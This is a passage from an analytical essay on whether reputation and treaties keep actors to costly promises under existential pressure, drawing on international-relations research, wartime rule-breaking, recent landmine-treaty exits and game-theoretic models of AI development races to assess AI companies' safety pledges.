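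Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, tested whether other states start disputes more often with a state that has a bad reputation. Their data covered 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to wars. In their measure, a state acquired a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and this reputation faded to nothing over ten years. The comparison allowed for factors such as distance, military power, alliances and how many disputes the state had recently been in.

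A state that had yielded in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that hadn't yielded for ten years. The increase was about 60 percent for challenges from states that had taken no part in the earlier dispute. This is the better measure of reputation because it excludes the wronged or victorious party. A state that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new challenge over territory, but yielding on other matters had no clear effect on territorial disputes. Replacing the leader who had backed down did not restore the state's reputation.

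These findings conflict with Press's less than they seem to. He studied how leaders reasoned during a crisis, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied whether a crisis began. They argue that past conduct shapes beliefs about what a rival cares about, and that once a crisis starts, leaders discuss those beliefs without mentioning where they came from. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had preferred to negotiate over colonial questions since Suez in 1956, and wrongly concluded that it would not fight. During the crisis, Argentine representatives said repeatedly that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight for them. A historian who read only those later statements would miss the role of reputation.

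The statistical data may miss weaknesses that other governments can see in states that yield, although the result survived a test that compared each pair of states only with itself over time. A critic argues in *The Credibility Myth Revisited* that the study does not measure reputation at all, but grants in a related reply on the defence website War on the Rocks that a state's past behaviour probably does influence its adversaries. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define reputation. More recent research has moved towards Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's view, and *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports growing agreement that both states and leaders acquire international reputations.

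Michael Tomz, an American political scientist, studied a different audience, the leader's own voters. Historical cases are a poor guide to how voters punish empty threats, because leaders who expect punishment will avoid making such threats, so the harshest punishments will never appear in the record. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, therefore uses an experiment with a representative sample of 1,127 American adults. All of them read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in the other he threatened to intervene but did nothing. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49 percent disapproved of the president's conduct, compared with 33 percent of those who read that he had stayed out, which makes the audience cost 16 percentage points.

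Tomz and three students then put a similar scenario to British members of parliament. When the prime minister made an empty threat, 59 percent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent when he stayed out. Only 47 members took part in this experiment, so the true gap could be from about 19 to 66 points. Still, politicians seem to expect a penalty, perhaps a larger one than voters would impose.

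Fear of voters will make a leader carry out a threat only if backing down would do more political damage than going to war. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz did not compare the two. We therefore cannot tell from a 16-point loss whether a leader would keep a dangerous commitment.

Researchers also disagree about what voters are punishing. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports another survey experiment and argues that voters who hear of an empty threat infer that the leader is incompetent. In the experiment, apparent incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. If that is right, a leader who competently explains why he changed course may lose very little.

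Most of this research concerns threats, whereas a safety pledge is a promise of restraint. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy and colleagues (2015) found that voters also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, though less severely than they punish an empty threat. Researchers who repeated the experiment in 2021 found no penalty for breaking the promise. The closest evidence on promises between states comes from alliances. In an article for War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that states that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms.

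### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that reputation can improve the conduct of a whole industry through what he calls a race to the top. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible and gains an advantage from it, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. In passages from his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

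This is plausible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and OpenAI later matched its commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But other pressures, such as the prospect of regulation, could also explain the copying. Amodei's account of recruitment comes from an interested party, and Mowshowitz suggests that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. If so, rivals would overestimate how much recruits care about it. The mistake would still improve rivals' conduct, but only until they discovered it.

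The size of the reward also limits which practices will spread. Suppose a practice costs $20 million a year and attracts researchers worth an extra $30 million. Rivals will copy it even if they don't care about safety. If the practice is a six-month delay that costs $2 billion, attracting the same researchers falls far short of justifying it. A race to the top should therefore spread cheap, visible practices much more readily than costly restraint. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, it probably accepted the larger of those costs for reasons other than recruiting.

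Outsiders can also read a company's safety policy more easily than they can check whether the company follows it, including how thoroughly it tested a model. If a breach would do 100 units of damage to a company's reputation when discovered, and the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the expected damage is only 30 units. Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could game a required risk report without much difficulty, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law alongside its own policy. He also says that AI companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's matching promise is therefore better evidence that companies copy commitments than that they copy the practices behind them.

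Buyers may care more about capability than about safety. A business can test in an afternoon whether a model writes good software, but it can't observe the chance that the developer's next model will help someone build a weapon. Most of the harm from such a weapon would fall on people other than the customer. Buyers do care strongly about some kinds of safety, because they don't want a model to leak their data or delete their files. This gives developers a commercial reason to make reliable products, but much less reason to delay a dangerous model that customers want.

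The strategy may also add to the pressure it is supposed to withstand. Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, and Mowshowitz objects that this encourages them to race towards more powerful systems as well as better practices. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, so Anthropic could ease the pressure a little without giving up the strategy.

### When the audience accepts the excuse

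Reputation protects a promise only if observers think worse of an actor that breaks it. Suppose a developer has kept one costly promise, and observers now see a 36 percent chance that it is sincere. In ordinary conditions, a sincere developer breaks such a promise 5 percent of the time, by mistake, while an opportunist breaks it 80 percent of the time. If the developer then breaks one, the observers' estimate falls to about 3 percent.

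Now suppose that keeping the promise would endanger the developer's survival, and everyone knows this. Observers think that even a sincere developer would break it 80 percent of the time, and an opportunist 95 percent of the time. After a breach, the developer's reputation falls by only 4 points, from 36 to 32 percent, compared with 33 points in ordinary times, because observers expected almost any developer to break the promise.

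Survey experiments suggest that audiences accept excuses. In one experiment during the American presidential transition of 2016, Donald Trump and Barack Obama could both reduce the penalty for backing down from a threat by saying that backing down was in America's interest. National interest is a much weaker excuse than survival. Among states, Morgenthau's view that a government may not sacrifice its own people gives leaders a reason to forgive one another for promises broken in real danger. If most governments share that view, reputation will do little to make them keep their promises in the cases that realists care about.

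The excuse has to be believable, though. Britain went to war with Germany within hours of hearing Bethmann-Hollweg plead necessity, although it had its own reasons to fight. Observers who can't verify the danger also have to allow for opportunists who falsely claim to be in danger. They may respond by distrusting every such claim, which would preserve some of the penalty for breaking a promise but also penalize actors whose danger is real.

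Employees and investors may be especially forgiving when an AI company breaks a safety pledge. They can hurt the company quickly by leaving or withholding money, but their jobs and savings depend on its survival. Members of the public have less reason to accept competition as an excuse, but they also have fewer ways to punish the company.

A developer that kept its promise despite the danger would gain much trust. On the same assumptions, observers would raise their estimate of the probability that it is sincere from 36 to 69 percent, because few opportunists would have done the same. But a company can benefit from that trust only if it survives, so it is a weak incentive for a company that expects to fail.

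## How states' prohibitions and treaties fared under threat

States have had to choose between their promises and their safety far more often than AI developers have, and their choices are better documented. It would count against the vital-interest condition if states often kept rules when their survival was threatened, or broke them when they were safe. The table gives an example of each combination of stakes and outcome.

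| | Rule broken | Rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | Unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War | No battlefield use of gas by Germany or Britain in the same war |
| **Low stakes** | Italian use of gas in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Routine compliance with treaties |

Four cases chosen to represent four categories can't show how common each outcome is, but they can help show whether danger or something else explains what a state did. One possible explanation is that states hold back when the enemy can retaliate. Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that armed forces tend to keep the rules that suit their established way of fighting. Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that people had come to see gas as illegitimate in itself, so leaders did not treat it as an ordinary weapon.

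### Submarines and merchant ships

The London Protocol of 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. A lifeboat counted as safe only if land or another vessel was close enough. To obey, a submarine had to surface, where even a small gun could sink it, and it had no room for a captured crew. The rule therefore took away most of the submarine's advantages.

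Germany accepted the protocol in November 1936 and at first told its submarines to obey it. One of them sank the British liner Athenia on the day Britain declared war, apparently by mistake. Over the following months the German navy lifted one restriction after another, and on 17 August 1940 Germany announced a total blockade of the waters around Britain. It abandoned what remained of the rule just after defeating France, at one of the safest points in its war.

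The United States abandoned the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, although German submarine warfare had helped bring it into the First World War. The historian Joel Holwitt found that American naval officers had prepared for this decision before the attack. Japan had badly damaged the American fleet but had no means of conquering the United States. Both countries broke the rule while fighting a world war, but neither did so to escape imminent destruction.

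Fear of retaliation explains more. The Royal Navy had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans, so Germany had little to lose if Britain answered in kind. Japan used its submarines mainly against warships, so the United States also had little to fear from retaliation. Legro's account helps explain why Germany and Britain acted differently. German submariners had trained to attack trade, whereas the Royal Navy saw submarines as support for its battle fleet and kept to the rule until the spring of 1940. His account fits the United States less well, because American submariners had also trained mainly to attack warships.

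Any taboo against unrestricted submarine warfare was weak. The Nuremberg judges declined to base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the British and Americans had fought in the same way.

### Gas in Europe

Britain and Germany both ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war. Britain, like many other states, reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so in effect it promised only not to use gas first.

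In June 1940, as France was collapsing, the head of the British Army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas against German troops if they landed in Britain. One of his officers objected that people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, supported the plan, and the Royal Air Force prepared to carry it out. Britain kept its promise not to use gas because Germany never invaded, but it had intended to break that promise if Germany did. This supports the realists, although a record of what happened on the battlefield doesn't show Britain's intention.

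In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using poison gas would benefit Britain. He wrote that he would use it only if it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. The first threshold is close to the vital-interest condition, but the second is much lower. He compared changes in moral attitudes to gas with changes in the length of women's skirts. The chiefs advised against using it because it would slow the Allied armies in France and invite attacks on British cities. Churchill was unconvinced but complained that he could not overcome "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Britain's survival was no longer in doubt, so the episode is weak evidence of how leaders behave in mortal danger. It does show that a leader with few scruples about gas still had to take other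 people's scruples into account.

Germany is a harder case for realists. In the last year of the war the Nazi state faced destruction, and it had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies had not prepared for. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces on D-Day, later wrote that they might have lost their foothold on Omaha Beach if Germany had used even a little gas there. Compassion cannot explain why Germany held back, because the same government was murdering millions of Jews and others, many of them with gas.

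A realist can answer that using gas would not have saved Germany and would have made its destruction more certain. Allied bombers could have dropped gas on German cities almost at will, and Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies also had nerve agents.

But Germany and Britain bombed each other's cities with ordinary bombs even though each could retaliate in kind. Price takes this as evidence that people put gas in a separate category. Legro points to the armies' plans, in which gas had little part. The German army in particular relied on rapid movement, which contaminated ground would have slowed. Price can reply that officers neglected gas partly because they expected law and public opinion to rule it out. Fear of retaliation seems to best explain Germany's restraint in 1944 and 1945, while the taboo helps explain why so few officers on either side had wanted to rely on gas.

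### Gas in Ethiopia

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928. It invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and that December, after an Ethiopian counterattack, Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas on soldiers and civilians. Benito Mussolini, the Italian dictator, risked a humiliation like Italy's defeat at Adwa in 1896, but no Ethiopian army could threaten Italy itself.

Ethiopia had no gas and hardly any aircraft, so it could not retaliate. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but it left out oil and lifted the sanctions in July 1936. A few years later Japan, which had signed the protocol without ratifying it, also used gas against Chinese forces that couldn't reply in kind, but it did not use gas against the Americans.

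Legro's theory partly explains Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia, because Italian airmen had already dropped gas in Libya in the 1920s and were familiar with the weapon. The taboo failed to stop Mussolini, though his government first denied using gas and then called it a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Price adds that many Europeans thought the rule applied to wars between "civilised" peoples. A norm can therefore be strong among one set of states and give little protection to outsiders.

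### Routine compliance

Most treaty obligations never force a state to choose between keeping its promise and protecting its vital interests. States deliver one another's mail, follow common rules for aircraft and leave foreign ambassadors alone. The lawyer Louis Henkin observed that nearly all states keep nearly all their obligations nearly all the time. They do so partly because a government that arrests a diplomat puts its own diplomats at risk, and partly because most officials follow established procedures. Every theory predicts good behaviour in these cases, so this evidence does little to show which theory is right.

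States also break minor obligations without being in danger or having much to gain. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records that Greece had still not finished destroying its stockpiled landmines, which the treaty required it to do by 2008. Organisational problems, such as delays in disposing of the mines, are a more plausible explanation than a threat to Greece's survival.

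### The laws of war in larger samples

James Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), studied wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He used a four-point scale to compare how well each side obeyed nine sets of rules, including those on gas, prisoners, civilians and conduct at sea. One side's conduct strongly predicted the other's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification was also associated with better conduct by democracies, but not by other states.

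This supports the repeated-game account, although both sides might behave badly because the war is bitter rather than because they are copying each other. Reciprocity also worked better for some rules than others. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians. Governments control when their forces use gas, but an individual soldier can kill a civilian without orders, and the enemy can't easily tell whether his commanders approved.

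In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than states that hadn't. This was true even of democracies and of wars in which both sides had signed. Their finding conflicts with Morrow's less than it seems to, because Morrow found compliance to be weakest in the treatment of civilians.

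They found more killing in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars fought for expansive aims. Long wars of attrition may make governments desperate, as realists would expect, but a state with expansive aims is trying to gain something, often at the expense of another state's survival. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Alexander Downes similarly attributed attacks on civilians to both desperation and the desire to annex territory. Only desperation fits the vital-interest condition.

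None of these studies measured how much obeying the rules raised a state's risk of elimination. They can therefore show that wars with heavy losses put pressure on states to break rules, but not how much danger leads a state to break one.

### Alliances that war put to the test

Honouring an alliance can be risky, because it may require a state to join a war that it could otherwise avoid. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell examined wars from 1816 to 1944 and found that states honoured their alliances about 75 percent of the time. An earlier count had put the figure at only 27 percent, largely because it often classed allies that stayed out of a war as unfaithful, even if their treaties hadn't required them to fight.

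Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann recounted the cases in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), extending the period to 2003. They found that states fulfilled their commitments about half the time overall, 66 percent of the time before 1945 and only 22 percent afterwards. The rate also depended on the promise:

| Promise | Share fulfilled in war |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 78% |
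| To join an attack | 74% |
| To defend an ally | 41% |
| Not to attack each other | 37% |

Defending an ally usually requires more sacrifice than staying neutral, so a realist would expect the difference between those two rates. The high rate for joint attacks is less impressive than it looks, because states often make such agreements shortly before a war they both want. The low rate for non-aggression pacts fits poorly with the strict vital-interest condition, because many of the states that broke them were not in danger themselves.

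The fall after 1945 may reflect which alliances were attacked rather than a decline in states' honesty. An attacker who expects an alliance to hold may choose another target, so war tests weak alliances more often than strong ones. For example, no state has invaded a European member of NATO, so NATO's promise to defend these members has never been counted as kept in such a war. In a 2003 study, Leeds found that states were more likely to violate an alliance when their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it, and such changes can make a promise inconvenient well before they make it dangerous to keep.

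### Treaties that ask for little

A different selection problem makes treaties look too effective. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) asked how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Suppose 95 states have no use for a weapon and sign a ban on it, while the five that want it stay out. Every signatory complies, even though the treaty has not changed any state's conduct.

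Armenia and Azerbaijan both stayed out of the mine ban. According to a document of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025), Armenia made its full participation depend on similar commitments from others in its region, while Azerbaijan said it could not join because of Armenia's military posture. Neither made a promise that it might have broken under pressure, so neither can appear in the treaty's record as a violator.

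Researchers can sometimes correct for this. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to restrict them. In 2005, Jana von Stein accounted for the conditions that had led governments to accept the rule and concluded that the commitment itself had much less effect than it had seemed to.

Downs and his colleagues were right that a high compliance rate proves little, but their argument doesn't show that every well-kept treaty required no real change from its members. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Some of those mines were probably obsolete, but governments that destroyed usable weapons gave up an option they had paid to keep.

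### Nuclear weapons and public opinion

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argued that deterrence cannot fully explain this, because the United States also held back against enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. She found that American leaders increasingly regarded first use as unacceptable, or at least believed that others did. In 1953, during the Korean War, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that they already saw it as a constraint.

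The danger of war with the Soviet Union, the objections of allies and a shortage of suitable targets also favoured restraint in Korea. More importantly for the vital-interest condition, the wars Tannenwald studied did not threaten the existence of the United States. Her evidence suggests that the taboo can outweigh a military advantage, but not that it would survive an existential threat.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) questioned whether the public shares the taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, they asked Americans to read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria and choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on it. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance, about 51 percent preferred the nuclear one. Many respondents seem to have been averse to nuclear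 weapons but willing to use them for a large enough gain.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked survey respondents to imagine a war in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion of Iran, which would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. The scenario did not require respondents to believe that the survival of the United States was at risk. About 56 percent preferred the bomb when told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent preferred it when told it would kill two million.

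These answers suggest that voters might not punish a president who used nuclear weapons. They cannot show what the president would do, because leaders also hear from allies, generals and lawyers, and must live with the consequences of a real order. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of records from American war games during the Cold War found that the officials and experts who played were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Their reluctance is also imperfect evidence, because they knew nobody would die, but they resembled actual decision-makers more closely than survey respondents do. If the taboo depends mainly on a small group of leaders and advisers, it could weaken quickly when different people take office.

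### Leaving a treaty before an attack

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and so endanger civilians later. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on or touching them. Between 2024 and 2026, five states that border Russia left one or both.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
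|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Mine ban | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine ban | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine ban | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The governments gave their reasons in formal notices. In the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), Lithuania recalled that it had signed the cluster munitions ban early to set an example for its region. Russia had not followed, and had used such weapons widely in Ukraine. In the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), Estonia called Russia's aggression an "existential threat" to its neighbours. Finland cited its independence and the need to prepare for a long, large-scale war in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025). Poland complained in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025) that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry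 created by our legal and moral restraint", which is the sucker's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

In these statements, the states identified a vital interest but didn't establish how much the treaties endangered it. Estonia claimed only that antipersonnel mines "could have a considerable role" when combined with other weapons. Latvia went further, saying in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that alternatives could not replace the defensive value of mines.

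In *Legality and Reality*, a paper for an Estonian research centre, Delval and Rogers (2026) point out that dense Russian minefields helped halt Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive by slowing its troops and holding them under fire. But this evidence covers mines of all kinds, including the anti-vehicle mines that the treaty allows, so it doesn't show how much worse a defender would do if it gave up only antipersonnel mines.

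The threat was also not immediate by the standard of the Danube case. None of the five states was at war with Russia. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that Finland's armed forces hope to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and have the mines in domestic production by 2028. A government can reasonably prepare years ahead for a war it fears, but this timetable doesn't suggest that Finland expected one within months.

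Other things changed besides Russia's conduct. The Swedish defence research agency FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* attributes Finland's decision above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, but also to political shifts in Finland and the United States. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the March 2025 announcement followed American suggestions that Washington might attach conditions to defending NATO allies. If a state relies on allies for its defence, losing confidence in them can make the same treaty more dangerous to keep.

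### An exit that closes when war begins

The treaties' withdrawal rules gave these governments a reason to leave early. Under Article 20 of each, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the departing state is in an armed conflict when that period ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. Delval and Rogers argue that the five states had seen this rule apply to Ukraine and left the mine ban while they still could.

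A rule meant to keep states in the treaty during war can lead them to leave in peacetime. Suppose that membership is worth 1 a year to a state, and that fighting a war without antipersonnel mines would mean a loss of 50. If the state could leave and arm itself on the day war began, it could stay until then. If it can't, each further year of membership carries an expected loss of 50 times the chance of war. The state then does better to leave once it thinks that chance exceeds 2 percent, and sooner if it needs years to make the mines.

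These exits support an extended version of the vital-interest condition, in which a state abandons a promise because it expects that the promise may endanger its survival later, when it can no longer leave. They do not support the strict version, because keeping the treaty had not created a near and probable danger that only withdrawal could remove. All five states that left the mine ban border Russia, and more than 160 others stayed, which is some evidence for the extended version.

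Norway has remained in the mine ban even though it also borders Russia, if only in the far north. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that Norway was among the states that formally objected to Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty. Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict, which the director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines cited as an example to others, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Lebanon's decision would be stronger evidence against the realists if the country had needed the mines for its defence.

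### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the ban

Ukraine had no such chance to leave in time. Russia, which never joined the treaty, launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 and has used antipersonnel mines extensively. Mine Action Review records that Ukraine announced its decision to withdraw at the end of June 2025. Within weeks, Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty as of 17 July, in the single sentence published in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025).

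The Mine Ban Treaty has no provision for suspension. According to Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), Ukraine justified its suspension by the rule about changed circumstances, which Hungary and Iceland had invoked unsuccessfully. Ukraine argued that it could not have foreseen the war with Russia because it had joined the treaty trusting in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

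Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign for the ban, replies that Ukraine accepted a treaty that forbids mines "under any circumstances". Ukraine could have foreseen some war, even if not this one. The organisation adds that the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances does not cover the outbreak of hostilities. Although the danger to Ukraine is real, this is the stronger legal argument, because a treaty about weapons would mean little if war released its members from it.

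*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members agreed at their December 2025 meeting that Ukraine could not suspend the treaty, but expressed only "regret" over the five lawful withdrawals. Ukraine did not attend. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that the final text was too weak on the withdrawals. The members thus responded more mildly to the states that withdrew lawfully than to Ukraine, which tried to suspend the treaty during a war, although Ukraine faced far greater danger.

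Human Rights Watch now says that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used new antipersonnel mines in violation of the treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) adds that these include 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones. Ukraine is therefore a clear case of a state breaking a rule while its independence is at stake. It is less clear whether Ukraine had to break this rule to survive because, as with the Baltic states, nobody has separated the value of antipersonnel mines from that of its other defences.

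As of November 2026, the Mine Ban Treaty has 162 members, including Ukraine. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland one million. According to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026), the campaign against landmines wrote to world leaders in October that the two countries had left the treaty but could still decide not to produce, transfer or use the weapons.

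## Models and experiments on AI development races

Researchers began modeling AI races a decade before Anthropic published its first safety policy, and they have recently run simplified versions with people and language models as players. Hardly any of these games include promises, so they are better evidence about competitive pressure than about commitments.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the winner's precautions determine the risk to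 everyone.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

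*s* = µ/(*en*),

and if this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Enmity (*e*) is the closest thing in this model to a vital interest. It is near 1 for a company that expects to collapse if it comes second and near 0 for one that expects to prosper anyway. With five teams and a µ of 2, teams start to cut precautions once *e* exceeds 0.4, even though losing at that level is still much better for them than a disaster. Pressure can therefore reduce safety even when it is well short of threatening a company's survival.

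The table gives the probability of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader has to guard against the runner-up. If the leader has a lead of ∆ and a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can draw level only by lowering its own safety to *s* − ∆. Its expected payoff is *s* − ∆ if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if it stays second, where *e* is the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins safely. The runner-up has no reason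 to challenge a leader whose safety level is ∆/*e* or lower. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader protects its position by accepting an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it can take every precaution. Anthropic's 2026 promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows similar reasoning.

The teams in this model learn how close their rivals are, which gives them a reason to hurry. Institutionalists value a different kind of information, which shows whether a rival is complying with an agreement. A third kind concerns the danger itself. Using a race model, RAND, an American research institute, suggests that incentives will favour faster development until rivals coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks.

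Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than haste. With an *e* of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one prize, that all teams feel the same enmity, and that each calculates its best response to the others. Since the race never repeats, nobody can punish a careless team later, and the reasons for keeping a promise in a repeated game don't apply.

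### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, doubted that AI development has a finishing line. They thought developers might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Being first might not be an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about the market and its regulation. They therefore presented their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

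They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a developer that cooperates alone, small gains from exploiting a cooperator, and large shared losses if everyone defects. The stag hunt described earlier shows how these conditions interact. A player should cooperate if the probability that the other will do so is at least

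(*P* − *S*)/((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)),

which was one third with the original payoffs (*R* = 5, *T* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0). If a player who cooperates alone gets 0.5 instead of 0, the necessary trust falls to one fifth. If exploiting a cooperator brings 2 instead of 3, it falls to one quarter. A developer risks much less by running a week of extra tests than by pausing for six months, so it needs less trust in its rivals to do so. But none of this works in a prisoner's dilemma unless *T* first falls below *R*.

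Askell and colleagues suggested four ways to improve these conditions: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that follow safety standards. They also warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Wendt made a similar point about states that treat one another as enemies.

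### Commitments with sanctions

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which each player follows a fixed strategy, compares its payoff with another player's, and is more likely to copy a strategy that has done better. Players also occasionally switch at random. The researchers then calculate how much time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

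In the model, a safe developer moves at speed 1 and spends resources on precautions. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, *v*, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability *r*. Suppose the final prize, *B*, is much larger than any earnings along the way. Per unit of time, two safe developers then get *B*/2 each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − *r*)*vB*/2 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets (1 − *r*)*vB*, and the safe one gets almost nothing.

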